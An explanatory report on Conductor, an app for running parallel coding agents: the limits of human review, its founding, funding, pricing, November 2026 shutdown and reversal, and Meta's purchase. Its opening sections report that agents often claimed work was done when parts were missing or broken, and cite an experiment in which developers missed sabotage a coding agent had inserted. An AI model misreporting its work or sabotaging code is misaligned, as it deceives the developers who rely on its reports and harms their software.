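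The developer can't assume that a "finished" message is accurate. In the same survey, about 41% of respondents said agents often reported work as done when parts of it were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that looked plausible but was wrong. If this happens with one agent in the Lisbon workspace, she will probably notice when she tries the checkout page. With five messages waiting, she may be tempted to accept one or two without checking.

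Agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a person reading attentively gets through 20 to 40, according to figures that Long and colleagues cite. A minute of an agent's writing could then take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. The overall ratio is lower because agents spend much of their time reading files and running tests, but the difference in speed still suggests why r is so hard to shrink.

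Many developers now have other agents review some of the code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, found that developers handed over review more than any other part of supervision. One developer had models from different companies check each other's work because each missed different problems. Another ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity because they found that a single review of everything produced generic advice. Some still did part of the supervision themselves to keep understanding their own code.

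Human review doesn't reliably catch problems either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they had barely reviewed the code. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted it. Deliberate sabotage is harder to spot than an ordinary bug, but a developer who misses it while watching one agent is unlikely to do better with five.

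### Half of hard changes are good enough to merge

The benchmark FrontierCode gives some idea of how many problems a reviewer should expect to find in an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the first version for the coding company Cognition in June 2026, in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They argued that models can already write working code, and that a benchmark should test whether a project's maintainer would merge it. An agent receives a real open-source repository and one issue to fix. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent hasn't seen with a checklist written by maintainers, covering correct behaviour, style and the project's conventions.

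In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark Cognition launched in October. That was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So even a leading model produced mergeable work only about half the time.

If that rate applied to the shop, the developer with four agents would still review four changes an hour but merge only two. She couldn't save time by skipping the bad ones, because she has to review a change to find out that it's bad. If she merged all four unread, the chance that all of them were good enough would be about 6%, assuming failures are independent.

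The 49% rate probably doesn't apply to the shop, because benchmark tasks aren't a sample of daily work. Cognition chose hard issues, and an agent that fails gets no second chance, whereas the shop's developer can leave a comment on line 12 and have a corrected version in a few minutes. An agent asked to fix a rounding bug is likely to succeed much more than 49% of the time. But everyday requests are often vaguer than a benchmark's, and a company's private code may have conventions that nobody has written down. The score also doesn't measure how often teams accept agents' pull requests in practice.

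### More code, more tasks, more value

People who run many agents often report very large gains. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, writes that his agents made more commits to one of his apps in two weeks than he had in five years. Nunemaker, on the *IndieRails Podcast*, estimates that he is working 1.3 to 1.5 times as many hours as before but "shipping 10x". By his own figures, he ships about seven times as much per hour.

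Groth's claim is about code, and it's easy to believe because agents write quickly and several can write more than one. But a commit can be a single line, and agents can make dozens while building a feature that nobody merges. Groth says he is now the bottleneck, even though he has one agent per project that hands out work to the others.

Whether developers finish more tasks is harder to establish. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had experienced open-source developers list their tasks, then randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second round that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first round and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. The confidence intervals, from 38% less to 9% more for the returning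 developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, both include zero.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helps most. Some people refused to take part for the same reason.

METR also considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran agents in parallel. Suppose the shop's developer spends an hour supervising three agents and fixes all three bugs. She could record an hour for each bug, because each was in progress for an hour, or 20 minutes for each, because she divided her attention among the three. Work with AI would appear to take three times as long under the first method.

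In other research from February, METR avoided this double counting by examining transcripts of its own staff's sessions with agents. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each window only once even if several sessions were active. This method is sensible, but it leaves out any window the person spent silently reading a diff, so it may miss some of the work that limits how many agents a person can run.

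The number of finished tasks can also overstate the value of the work. Ten small fixes that nobody would have bothered with before count as ten tasks, but customers may not notice any of them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff gave the smallest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from METR's earlier work how badly people judge their own speed.

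There is good evidence that developers produce more code with AI, and that they finish more tasks when the tasks are short, separate and need no review. The evidence that they produce more value is mostly people's own estimates. Almost all of these figures compare working with AI to working without it, or one interface to another, so they don't show how much a third or fourth agent adds. A developer could get a rough answer for her own project by running two agents one month and four the next, then comparing how many changes she merged per hour of her own time, excluding any she had to redo.

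## Who founded Conductor, and how did it grow?

Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos met playing ultimate frisbee at Brown University and started their company in the summer of 2024. Holtz became chief executive and de Campos chief technology officer.

Holtz told Cloudflare TV's *Code Generation* that he had taken a couple of computer science classes but only discovered programming around the end of college. His first project was a website for the New York apartment he shared with friends in 2018, which included a list of their parties. He worked as a quantitative developer at the hedge fund Point72, then led growth at Replicate, a service for running AI models, where he made demonstrations and posted them online. In the best known, an imitation of David Attenborough's voice narrated whatever Holtz was doing in front of his webcam; Attenborough saw it and, according to Holtz, "didn't love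 it".

De Campos researched automated negotiating agents at Brown and later built machine learning infrastructure at Netflix, according to Conductor's hiring page. The founders wrote in their first launch post that his systems at Netflix chose the artwork viewers see for each show.

These biographies come from the founders themselves and agree except on where Holtz worked just before Conductor. Y Combinator's *Product Engineer*, a job advertisement, says the founders quit Point72 and Netflix to start Conductor. But Holtz's own profile puts Replicate after Point72, and the launch post also says he came from Replicate, so the advertisement seems to have left out that job.

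### Melty, Chorus and the change of product

The pair joined the summer 2024 group at Y Combinator, which funds startups in batches and coaches them for a few months. They didn't arrive with a code editor in mind. According to *Solving Real Friction*, a written summary of an interview the founders gave in 2026, they went through 12 ideas, starting with an AI that booked tennis courts through a web browser. Their friends hated the prototypes. Aaron Epstein, the company's primary partner at Y Combinator, advised them to make something that the two of them wanted, so they turned to tools for programmers. (The summary turns Holtz's "slop-free zones" into "slot-free zones", so its smaller details may not be reliable.)

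The result was Melty, an open-source AI code editor. The founders introduced it after 28 days of work in Y Combinator's *Melty*, dated 2 September 2024, and said it was already writing about half of its own code. Melty could change code across several files, build a web app from scratch and write its own commits.

Melty had started as an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. About two weeks in, the founders made their own version of the whole editor, as Cursor and other companies were doing. Unlike the others, theirs had a mode that filled the screen and hid the code. Holtz called it "engineering manager mode". The founders liked this mode so much that they dropped the editor around it and made Melty a separate app.

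They were also experimenting with sending a prompt to several models while the user was still typing, so that a choice of answers would be ready when the user pressed Enter. This used far more tokens than a normal chat, but the founders were betting that tokens would get cheaper.

By the end of 2024, the company had a chat app that put the same question to several models at once. Chorus (2025) records a "multichat experiment" on 20 December and the change of name to Chorus four days later. The app had some devoted users, including Congdon (2025), who says in *Chorus is Good Software* that within days of trying it he was recommending it to everyone he talked to about AI. But Chorus was for conversations with models, and users still had to do any resulting work themselves.

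The founders seem to have moved away from Melty because several companies were already building AI editors on top of VS Code, and because the models of 2024 weren't good enough for what they wanted to build instead. According to *Solving Real Friction*, the founders' early attempts at something like Conductor failed because the models needed too much supervision.

Claude Code changed that. By June 2025 the founders were using it for most of their programming, and they wanted to run more than one copy at once. They tried using three clones of their repository but found this clumsy. Holtz built a prototype of Conductor in a few days. De Campos, whose job was to turn Holtz's quick experiments into solid software, told him that it wasn't at all what he had wanted but was really impressive. They released the first version three weeks after coding began.

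Conductor kept Melty's idea that a person managing agents doesn't need to look at the code all the time. On the Mastra podcast, Holtz said he hadn't wanted to include a terminal because he didn't think terminals were the future. He now admits the terminal has remained useful. The team also gave in to users who wanted to edit code inside the app, and added an editing feature called "caveman mode".

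The company stopped treating Chorus as a main product and released its code publicly. Congdon was writing in December 2025, so Conductor had apparently replaced it within about five months of launching.

### The launch in July 2025

Holtz presented the app on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, on 17 July 2025. The first comment in Hacker News' *Show HN* (2025) warned people not to use it. Conductor required permission to read and change every repository in a user's GitHub account, and the commenter couldn't find a privacy policy. Another user had hoped for a simple way to manage worktrees of a project already on his computer, but the app downloaded a new copy from GitHub, and he would have to reinstall the project's many libraries for every workspace.

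Conductor has since published a privacy policy. The current setup for local projects also avoids both the extra GitHub permissions and the fresh download.

Others in the thread recognised the problem the founders were trying to solve. One person who ran agents in separate terminal windows said it was easy to forget one that was waiting for confirmation when three or more were running.

In August the founders also launched Conductor on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products, and the comments there were much warmer. One user had cancelled a Cursor membership, and another said Conductor had made them five to ten times as productive. Holtz recalled "the v1 Melty days" in his reply to the second user, who probably already liked his work. Launch-day praise is also a poor predictor of how many people will still be using a product six months later.

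Conductor's announcement of the sale says the core product launched in July 2025, and the Hacker News thread is also from that summer. Some reports of the sale give the wrong date. *Meta und OpenAI kaufen Coding-Agent-Startups* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the launch in summer 2026, perhaps because Conductor Cloud opened to the public in July 2026.

### The $22 million round

On 30 March 2026, Conductor (2026) announced a $22 million Series A, typically a startup's first large investment after its seed round. The money came from the venture capital firms Spark and Matrix, with smaller backers including Y Combinator and the founders of the software companies Notion and Linear. Ilya Sukhar of Matrix, who had also led the seed round, joined the board. Conductor's hiring page lists a total of $24 million raised, so it had raised about $2 million before the Series A.

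Conductor didn't publish a valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company the new investors bought. Even if Meta's price became public, outsiders would struggle to tell how well those investors had done.

The company stayed small. Different versions of its Y Combinator profile list four and six employees, and ten people signed the farewell letter in November. One employee, Guillaume Sabran, had been among the app's heaviest early users. According to Standout, a website that profiles startups and their staff, he joined in April through Conductor's acquisition of cmd, his AI tool for people who write Apple software. Standout also reports that Omid Mogasemi, a founding engineer at Conductor, has worked on Claude Code at Anthropic since February 2026.

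Conductor's job advertisements offered engineers salaries of up to $300,000. Ten people at that salary would cost $3 million a year, and the company sold itself seven months after announcing the $22 million. A shortage of money probably wasn't the reason for the sale, unless its cloud machines were extremely expensive to run.

Employees may have welcomed a sale because of their shares in the company. At one point Conductor was offering new engineers between 0.5% and 2% of its shares, and the founders wrote that they gave out more stock than other companies because they hired fewer people. The terms of the sale are undisclosed, so it is unclear how much those shares paid.

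### Who used it

According to the funding post, Conductor's number of users had grown tenfold since January. If the company counted from 1 January, the number doubled about every 27 days. The post doesn't give the number at the start or the end, so the growth could have been, for example, from 500 users to 5,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000.

By August, about three months before the sale, Conductor's *Pricing* described the product as "Trusted by 100k+ builders". The company didn't define a builder, so the figure could include everyone who had ever created an account or downloaded the app, even people who tried it once in 2025 and never opened it again. The number of people running agents in Conductor in a typical week would be much more informative, but the company left out both that and the number of paying users from its funding post and price list.

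In its funding post, Conductor named 12 companies that each had "dozens of engineers" using the app: Google, Meta, HubSpot, Chime, Intercom, Ramp, Datadog, Block, Flexport, Rippling, Amazon and Spotify. Meta's engineers were therefore using Conductor at least seven months before Meta bought it.

The companies on the list account for a small part of Conductor's users. If "dozens" means about 50 at each company, the 12 companies had about 600 users in total. At Google or Amazon, 50 engineers could be a few teams that like trying new tools. The post also doesn't say that any of the 12 companies was a paying customer. The Mac app was free, so engineers could use it without their employers buying anything.

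The same post says that Y Combinator startups "are writing 100% of their code in Conductor". The founders presumably meant some of these startups, since Y Combinator has funded thousands of companies and many use other tools.

The price list displays the names of eight companies, four of which had other ties to Conductor. Y Combinator and the founders of Notion and Linear had invested in it, and Vercel supplied the machines for Conductor Cloud. The other four were Ramp, Square, PostHog and Spotify. The first four may still have been real users, and the founders of Linear and Notion may well have invested because their engineers liked the app. But their names are weaker evidence of demand than those of companies with no connection to Conductor.

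### From a free app to paid plans

Before Conductor, the company sold an optional subscription to Chorus that gave people access to models through its servers, though they could also use their own API keys. At launch, Conductor used people's existing Claude Code logins, so the company didn't sell access to models, and it didn't charge for the app either.

Running the agents on remote machines gave Conductor something to sell, since customers generally expect to pay for using someone else's computers. Holtz's explanation for the move was technical. He said on the Mastra podcast that the team had begun discussing a cloud version in December 2025 but hesitated because they didn't know how long models would be able to work unattended. Claude Fable, Anthropic's new model, ended their hesitation, because an agent that might run for days was no use on a laptop that its owner wanted to close.

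In August 2026 the company offered four plans:

| Plan | Price | What the customer got |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Agents on the user's own Mac |
| Pro | $50 a month | Cloud workspaces, shared chats and the programming interface, for teams of up to five |
| Teams | $60 a month per user | The same for larger teams, with central billing and an admin portal |
| Enterprise | By negotiation | Extra security and privacy controls, and dedicated support |

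The Teams plan was by invitation only. The price list doesn't mention Conductor taking a share of what customers paid for the models, so its income depended on how many people wanted the cloud service.

Conductor hasn't published its revenue. If 2% of 100,000 users had paid $50 a month, the company would have earned $1.2 million a year, or $6 million if 10% had paid. These percentages are invented, and the true share could be below 2%.

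Conductor would have spent some of that money on computers. On the price list, the Pro plan included "a bunch of cloud workspace hours", and a customer who kept several agents busy all day might have cost Conductor more than $50 a month. The planned usage charges would have solved this problem but made the service less attractive to its heaviest users.

Conductor also had to persuade its existing users to leave a free app that already worked and move to the cloud. Holtz said the team was still figuring out how to do this, because moving meant setting up a new computer, and "no one likes doing it".

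On 4 November, fourteen weeks after the general launch of its cloud service, Conductor stopped accepting new customers. It let existing Pro users keep their paid features for free and promised refunds to active subscribers.

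## Did Conductor shut down after the sale?

Conductor did not shut down. The company announced a staged shutdown on 4 November 2026 but dropped the plan about a week later, and the Mac app stayed in service. The company was due to make Conductor Cloud read-only on 13 November, one day after a news report that the plan had changed, but neither its changelog nor its home page shows whether it did.

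### The plan announced on 4 November

Conductor set out four steps:

| Date | What was due to happen |
|---|---|
| 4 November | No new sign-ups or downloads. Free users can no longer upgrade, and paying users keep their paid features free of charge. |
| 13 November | Conductor Cloud becomes read-only. Users can read old chats and export data but can't send messages. Active subscribers get a refund. |
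| 20 November | Conductor Cloud closes, and the company starts deleting its users' cloud data. |
| Early 2027 | Local Conductor, which gets new models and critical bug fixes until then, starts to wind down. |

Holtz's letter at the top of the same page mentions only the cloud closure. He wrote that everything else would "keep working as normal" until the team had something new to offer. The end of the Mac app is mentioned further down, in the timeline and the questions and answers, so a user who read only the letter could have missed it.

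Cloud users had nine days to finish or move any work in progress, because after that their agents could no longer receive messages and so couldn't take on new tasks or correct old ones. They had another week to download the rest. A customer who joined when Conductor opened the service to the public in July would have had to leave after 16 weeks.

In a blog post from 9 November, *Conductor is joining Meta. What that means if you run parallel agents* (2026), GitKraken called two weeks to leave the cloud "pretty tight", especially for people who had built scripts around it. GitKraken sells a competing tool and had a reason to emphasize the inconvenience, so its post is poor evidence of how Conductor's users felt. But the point about scripts is fair. A team whose bot passed bug reports to cloud agents would have had to rebuild it elsewhere, and the bot would presumably have stopped working on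 the 13th, when the agents stopped accepting messages.

Local users had more time, but the Mac app would have become outdated quickly once updates stopped. Between 2 October and 9 November, Conductor moved its bundled copy of Claude Code from version 2.1.286 to 2.1.321. It also had to release a fix after adding OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in late September, because the model failed for people who had signed in to Codex with ChatGPT. Without updates, the app might still have opened in mid-2027, but it would have lacked the newest models, and a change to one of the agents would probably have broken it eventually.

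### The change of plan

On 12 November the news site RuntimeWire reported that Holtz had said Conductor's development would continue inside Meta. By 24 November, Conductor had added an update to the changelog entry that had announced the closure: "Conductor isn't shutting down. Conductor is back." The company left the old closure dates in place directly above the update.

Releasebot's *Conductor Release Notes* (2026), an outside copy of the changelog last updated on 11 November, has the closure schedule without the new line. This suggests that the line was added later, but it isn't conclusive because Releasebot may not recheck old entries every time. On 9 November, Conductor was still repairing a link in its app's closure notice that opened the home page instead of the announcement, so someone there evidently still expected users to need it. The plan therefore seems to have changed between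 9 and 12 November, or at least the engineers hadn't heard of a change before then.

The phrase "Conductor is back" is odd because the app had never gone away. It may mean that new users could download it again, or it may just be cheerful wording. The update also doesn't mention the cloud service by name.

The notes for version 0.94.2, a small update that Conductor released some time between 9 and 24 November, give a better clue about the cloud service. The only line in the notes is about the removal of the shutdown banner from cloud workspaces. Conductor probably wouldn't have removed it if it had been about to delete the workspaces. But if the update came out on 12 November, it shows only what the company intended that day, and the service could still have been interrupted afterwards.

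In its changelog, Conductor gave no reason for the change. The company had received at least one public complaint about the short notice, from a competitor, but the order of events doesn't show that complaints led to the change. Meta might equally have wanted to keep the product's users, or the team might have needed more time to work on its replacement.

Articles from the first week are now out of date. Dina's 6 November article gave closing dates that were correct at the time, but anyone who reads it without the later update will assume that the cloud service closed on 20 November and that the Mac app has only a few months left.

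### What was still running afterwards

The evidence is better for some parts of the product than for others:

| | Last confirmed state | Later signs |
|---|---|---|
| Local Conductor | In service, with version 0.94.2 out by 24 November | New banner on the website by 3 December |
| New sign-ups and downloads | Closed on 4 November | Download button on the home page on 25 November |
| Conductor Cloud | Running on 9 November, with closure planned | Closure banner gone by 24 November; home page still advertising the service on 25 November |
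| Deletion of cloud data | Planned to start on 20 November | None |
| Payment | Paid features free from 4 November | None |

Both the app and the cloud service were probably open on 25 November, whether they had reopened or had never fully closed. That day, Conductor's home page had a "Get Conductor" button, and the company was advertising the ability to run a team of agents in the cloud. A company that had closed its cloud service five days earlier would be unlikely to advertise it at the top of its home page. But companies do leave old pages up, and a download button doesn't prove that a new user could complete the sign-up.

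The site's banner had read "Conductor is joining Meta" since the sale, but by 3 December Conductor (2026) had changed it to "Building Conductor at Meta". The new wording agrees with what Holtz said, as reported by RuntimeWire. It also keeps the product's name, which suggests that Meta doesn't plan to retire the name immediately.

The original plan was to maintain Conductor with new models and critical fixes. The release of 9 November fits that plan, as it added Claude Fable 5.2, made update checks more reliable and fixed four bugs. By 24 November, the only later change in the changelog was the removal of the banner. Conductor's previous four numbered releases had come out between five and 13 days apart, so a gap of at least 15 days was longer than usual, though not surprising for a team that had just changed employers. The banner's removal is weaker evidence of continued development than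 a run of new features would be.

The reversal also made it unclear what the promised replacement would be. The team had originally planned to wind down local Conductor at about the time it released a new product, so users would move from one to the other. With the shutdown cancelled, the new product could be a later version of Conductor or a separate app alongside it.

### What users could keep

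Suppose that when the online shop's developer read the announcement on 4 November, she had two workspaces on her Mac, Lisbon and Nairobi, and a third, Osaka, in the cloud.

She had little to fear for the code in the local workspaces. The agents' commits are in the repository that she already had before she installed Conductor. If she deleted the app, she could open a terminal in her usual folder and type:

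```
git branch
git merge fix-tax
```

The first command lists her branches, including those Conductor created, and the second merges the tax fix into the branch she has open. She would need to commit any work the agent hasn't committed before deleting the workspace's folder.

She should also be careful when archiving workspaces. Conductor has a setting that deletes a branch when the user archives its workspace, and in June Conductor fixed a bug that could make the app ignore the user's choice. Someone who archives twenty workspaces before leaving Conductor could accidentally delete unmerged work.

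The Osaka workspace is different because its repository is on a remote machine. A commit there is lost when the machine is wiped, unless the developer or her agent has uploaded the branch to GitHub. If she has opened a pull request, the branch is already there. But if the agent committed its work and stopped, the only copy of the email fix might be on a machine that Conductor planned to wipe.

Conductor gave cloud users two ways to keep their data. They could right-click a workspace and choose "Transfer to local", which moved it and its chats to their Mac, or download an archive of all their data from the account settings. The transfer is more useful to someone who wants to continue working. The company didn't describe the archive's format in the announcement, and other agent managers might not be able to open it.

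A transferred workspace also loses most of its paid features, including the remote machine and the link for colleagues, though its owner can still control it from a phone. The announcement doesn't explain how to move routines, which are saved jobs that create cloud workspaces automatically.

A developer may need her old chats even if her code is safe. Git records what the tax agent changed, but the chat may contain the only explanation of why the agent calculated tax on the full price instead of the discounted one. If she or the agent copied that explanation into the commit message or pull request, it will still be available without the app. Otherwise she would need the chat, which Git doesn't store.

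Some settings would survive but be hard to use. Conductor lets a project keep its scripts in a settings file inside the project's folder, which anyone can read without the app. But the shop's saved command for starting its test server takes its port number from `CONDUCTOR_PORT`, which only Conductor sets. In an ordinary terminal, the command would run with no number after `--port` and would probably fail. She could fix this in a minute once she knew the cause. Custom shortcuts, pinned workspaces and other preferences are specific to Conductor and would be useless in another tool.

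The refund covered the developer's payments to Conductor, not her Claude or ChatGPT subscription, which she could keep using with other software. Conductor promised refunds to active subscribers, including those who had just joined, but didn't say whether they would get back a whole month's fee or only the unused part. Keeping the cloud service open costs money, but Conductor didn't say in its update whether the refunds still applied after the reversal or when it would start charging again.

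### The promise about data

Conductor's promise not to sell users' data or train models on it originally had to hold for only a few months, because Conductor said in the same answer that it would shut the app down in early 2027 and delete all user data then.

Conductor tied the deletion of users' data to a shutdown that it then cancelled, and its update doesn't set a new date. The data may therefore stay with a Meta product indefinitely, so the promise matters much more than it did on 4 November. Conductor has neither withdrawn nor repeated the promise in the changelog.

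The promise also rules out only two uses of the data, selling it and training on it. It doesn't rule out studying users' behavior in Conductor to design the next product, which most software companies would consider normal. It also can't cover what Anthropic or OpenAI does with the prompts the agents send them, since those companies have their own terms.

Cloud users have the most data at stake because Conductor stores their chats on its servers. Local users may also have sent the company private data without realising it. Until Conductor changed its error reports in mid-October, those sent when the app failed to name a branch in the background could include message text and a workspace's environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and API keys. The company didn't say how many of these reports it had received or how long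 it kept them.

A developer who is worried about this can replace the shop's database password and API keys right away, which makes any old copies useless. That won't protect her chats or source code, so if she wants those removed while the app stays open, she will probably have to ask Conductor to delete them.

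## Why did Meta buy Conductor?

Meta has given no reason for buying Conductor. It confirmed the deal but declined to say more, so the only stated motives come from Charlie Holtz and unnamed people who spoke to Axios.

Holtz spoke of plans for "the next interface" but didn't say what it would be for. He had earlier called getting one person to run more than five agents "an interface challenge". The next interface could be a better tool for programmers, or a way for anyone to direct AI agents on any kind of work.

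Axios's sources gave more specific reasons. They cited the team's fast product work and attention to developers, and expected both to help with Meta's next coding products. People who know about a deal this early often work for one of the companies or have money in it, so they were unlikely to criticise it. Still, they talked about the team and what it might build next and didn't mention Conductor's 100,000 users, which suggests that Meta wanted the team more than the users.

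### Muse Code and the models behind it

Meta was late to coding agents. Conductor had been running Claude Code for a year when Meta released an early version of its own agent, Muse Code, on 5 August 2026. Engadget's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* describes it as a competitor to Claude Code and Codex. A developer types a request into a terminal, and Muse Code plans the change, writes the code and checks the result. It can also divide a task among sub-agents, which it starts and directs itself. By late September Meta had taken Muse Code out of beta.

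Meta released a new model, Muse Spark 1.2, with the agent, and its coding models improved quickly over the next ten weeks. These are scores on DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark of long programming tasks:

| Model | Available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Before August 2026 | 53.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 59.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 21 September | 75.4 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 79.0 |
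| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | For comparison | 74.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | For comparison | 74.1 |

The first two scores come from van Weelie's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (2026), and the third from Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*. The rest come from Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the October launch. Meta published all of these numbers itself, but its two results for Muse Spark 1.2 differ. On its product page, Muse Spark 1.2 scores 55.0, about four points below the launch figure, perhaps because Meta ran the test with different settings. Muse Wonder Full leads Opus 5.5 by only about five points, which is not much more than the difference between those two results.

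Other results were weaker. The standard version of Muse Wonder scored 50.0 on ProgramBench, another coding benchmark, against 70.5 for Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder Full came first in six of the 14 rows of Meta's comparison. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 on its general index of model ability. Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. In October, Meta's best model was close to its rivals' best, though Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

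*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that developers can use the Muse Wonder models only through Meta's cloud and that Meta wants to keep them proprietary. Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta released Muse Spark Open. Anyone can download this model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own machines. It is very large, with 816 billion parameters, but two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each can hold it. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes running Muse Code with the model on such machines, without the cloud, to fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

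Meta had much less success in getting developers to use its agent, Muse Code. Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, counted 568 public attributions to the agent on GitHub by 12 October. It ranked 29th among all the agents in the index and 25th of the 40 that run in a terminal. The count leaves out private code, where most companies' work happens, and any work that the agent didn't sign. Muse Code was also only ten weeks old. Still, an agent with millions of regular users would surely have had more public attributions.

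Dina reports that the Muse assistant, Meta's general chatbot, has more than 10 million users. Cornelißen attributes that figure to Muse Code, which is far less plausible.

When it bought Conductor, Meta had good coding models and an agent that few developers visibly used. Conductor, which had no model, made an app that developers had chosen over plain terminal windows.

### What AI companies get from coding products

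Developers pay more for AI than most people do. Muse Code's two paid plans cost $50 and $200 a month. If all 100,000 "builders" that Conductor advertised had bought the $50 plan, Meta would have earned $60 million a year. Few of them would have, and even $60 million is tiny compared with the well over $100 billion a year that Meta brings in from advertising.

Meta may be less interested in earning this income than in depriving its competitors of it. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about an earlier Muse Spark model, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". It also notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, while companies that rely on subscriptions and API charges can't. A cheap coding agent that only broke even could still be worthwhile for Meta, because it would force Anthropic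 and OpenAI to charge less.

Developers also use AI for much of the working day. Dina notes that Axios called them the most important power users of AI, and more than half of the people Long and colleagues interviewed usually had three coding sessions running at once. When an agent tries to fix the online shop's tax bug, the tests pass or fail, and the developer merges the branch or deletes it, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe may never tell it how dinner turned out. A company allowed to learn from such coding results gets a large supply of tasks with fairly clear outcomes.

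The product and the model can also improve each other. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with Muse Code so that the model would perform at its best inside that agent, according to a passage quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the most important quality in a model is now its ability to use tools over long sequences of steps. He sees Meta's release of a coding agent as part of getting that to work.

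AI companies can also use coding agents in their own research. Researchers write code to prepare data, train models and test them, so an agent that helps with this work could bring the next model sooner. At the low end of the estimates in METR's May 2026 survey, AI tools make work 1.4 times as valuable, so 1,000 researchers would do the work of 1,400. Even that may be too high, and faster programming doesn't give a laboratory more chips for experiments. But a much smaller gain would still be worth more to Meta than Conductor's subscription revenue.

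These reasons explain why Meta wants a successful coding product, but not why it bought Conductor, since it could have assigned ten of its own engineers to build an agent manager.

### Hiring the team

A buyer that mainly wants a company's staff will move them as a team to new work and care little about their old product. Meta's deal looked like this at first, because the team was starting on something new and the old app was due to close.

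Conductor stopped accepting new sign-ups and downloads on the day the sale was announced, even though the news was probably bringing it more attention than ever. A company trying to win developers would normally want to let new users in. Refusing them makes sense if Meta valued the people who made the app more than the app.

The team had also done an unusual amount for its size. It released its first version within weeks and went on to run two apps and a cloud service with about ten people. Over sixteen months, it had learned which features developers actually use. Meta would have found that judgement harder to copy than the features themselves, many of which are visible to anyone who downloads the app.

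If most of the money depended on Conductor's staff staying at Meta, that would be more direct evidence that Meta bought the company to hire them. Neither side has disclosed such terms, and the Meta branding on Conductor's website is evidence against a pure hiring deal.

The reversal weakens this explanation a little, because someone has to maintain an app that stays open, which takes time away from the new project. But the original plan is better evidence of what the two sides intended when they agreed to the sale. The reversal may only reflect something one of them learned afterwards. Neither has said who drew up the original plan, so it is also possible that Conductor's team wanted to close the app and Meta persuaded them not to.

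### An interface for Muse Code

Muse Code can run agents in parallel. Meta's developer guide on "agent fan-out" explains how to put sub-agents into isolated worktrees so that they don't interfere with each other. Conductor uses the same method, so Meta didn't need to buy the company to get this capability.

Muse Code lacks a good place for a person to watch and steer the work. It runs in a terminal, where text scrolls past in a single column. The shop's developer can ask it to fix three bugs with three sub-agents, but Conductor is much better suited to trying the checkout page, commenting on one line of the tax fix and merging that fix while the other two agents keep working. Conductor's engineers had already worked through problems that any graphical version of Muse Code would face, such as how to show which agent is waiting for an answer.

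If Meta bought Conductor for this purpose, the team should eventually release an app built around Muse Code, or Conductor should start to favour Meta's agent over the others. Neither had happened by early December. Conductor runs Muse Code, but as one of six agents. The best evidence is indirect: Holtz's remark about the next interface, the promise of a new product early in 2027, and the team's place beside Nat Friedman, the division's head of product. The picture at the top of Conductor's announcement also has the file name `muse-still`, which suggests that someone was already linking the company with Meta's Muse brand, though a file name is weak evidence.

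The planned wind-down fits this explanation well, since it would have moved users from the old app to its successor. The reversal also fits if Meta decided it would be easier to introduce Muse Code to developers inside an app they already used than to close the app and invite them back months later. But because the explanation fits both the plan and its reversal, neither supports it much, and the new product will be a far better test.

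Hiring and the interface are also hard to separate, because Meta would want these people for their skill at building interfaces. Together they explain the published facts better than the other three explanations do. It is unclear whether the new interface will be for programmers. *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents Meta's best models as leaders in "personal and professional agents" and a step towards "personal superintelligence", and coding is only part of that. Conductor worked on problems such as showing a person what several agents have done and what needs a decision, which also come up when agents book flights and answer email.

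### Better tools for Meta's own engineers

Dozens of Meta's engineers were using Conductor by March 2026, according to the startup's funding announcement. Meta employs many thousands of engineers, and if a better tool made them even 1% more productive, the gain could easily cover the price of a ten-person startup.

Meta could have used Conductor without buying it. The Mac app was free, and a large customer could have asked for extra security controls under the Enterprise plan. Ownership would help if Meta wanted to make deep changes to the app. Meta keeps much of its code in Sapling, its own version control system, whereas Conductor depends on Git worktrees and its cloud service accepts only GitHub repositories. Adapting the app to Meta's main codebase would take substantial work, and Conductor's makers would be the obvious people to do it.

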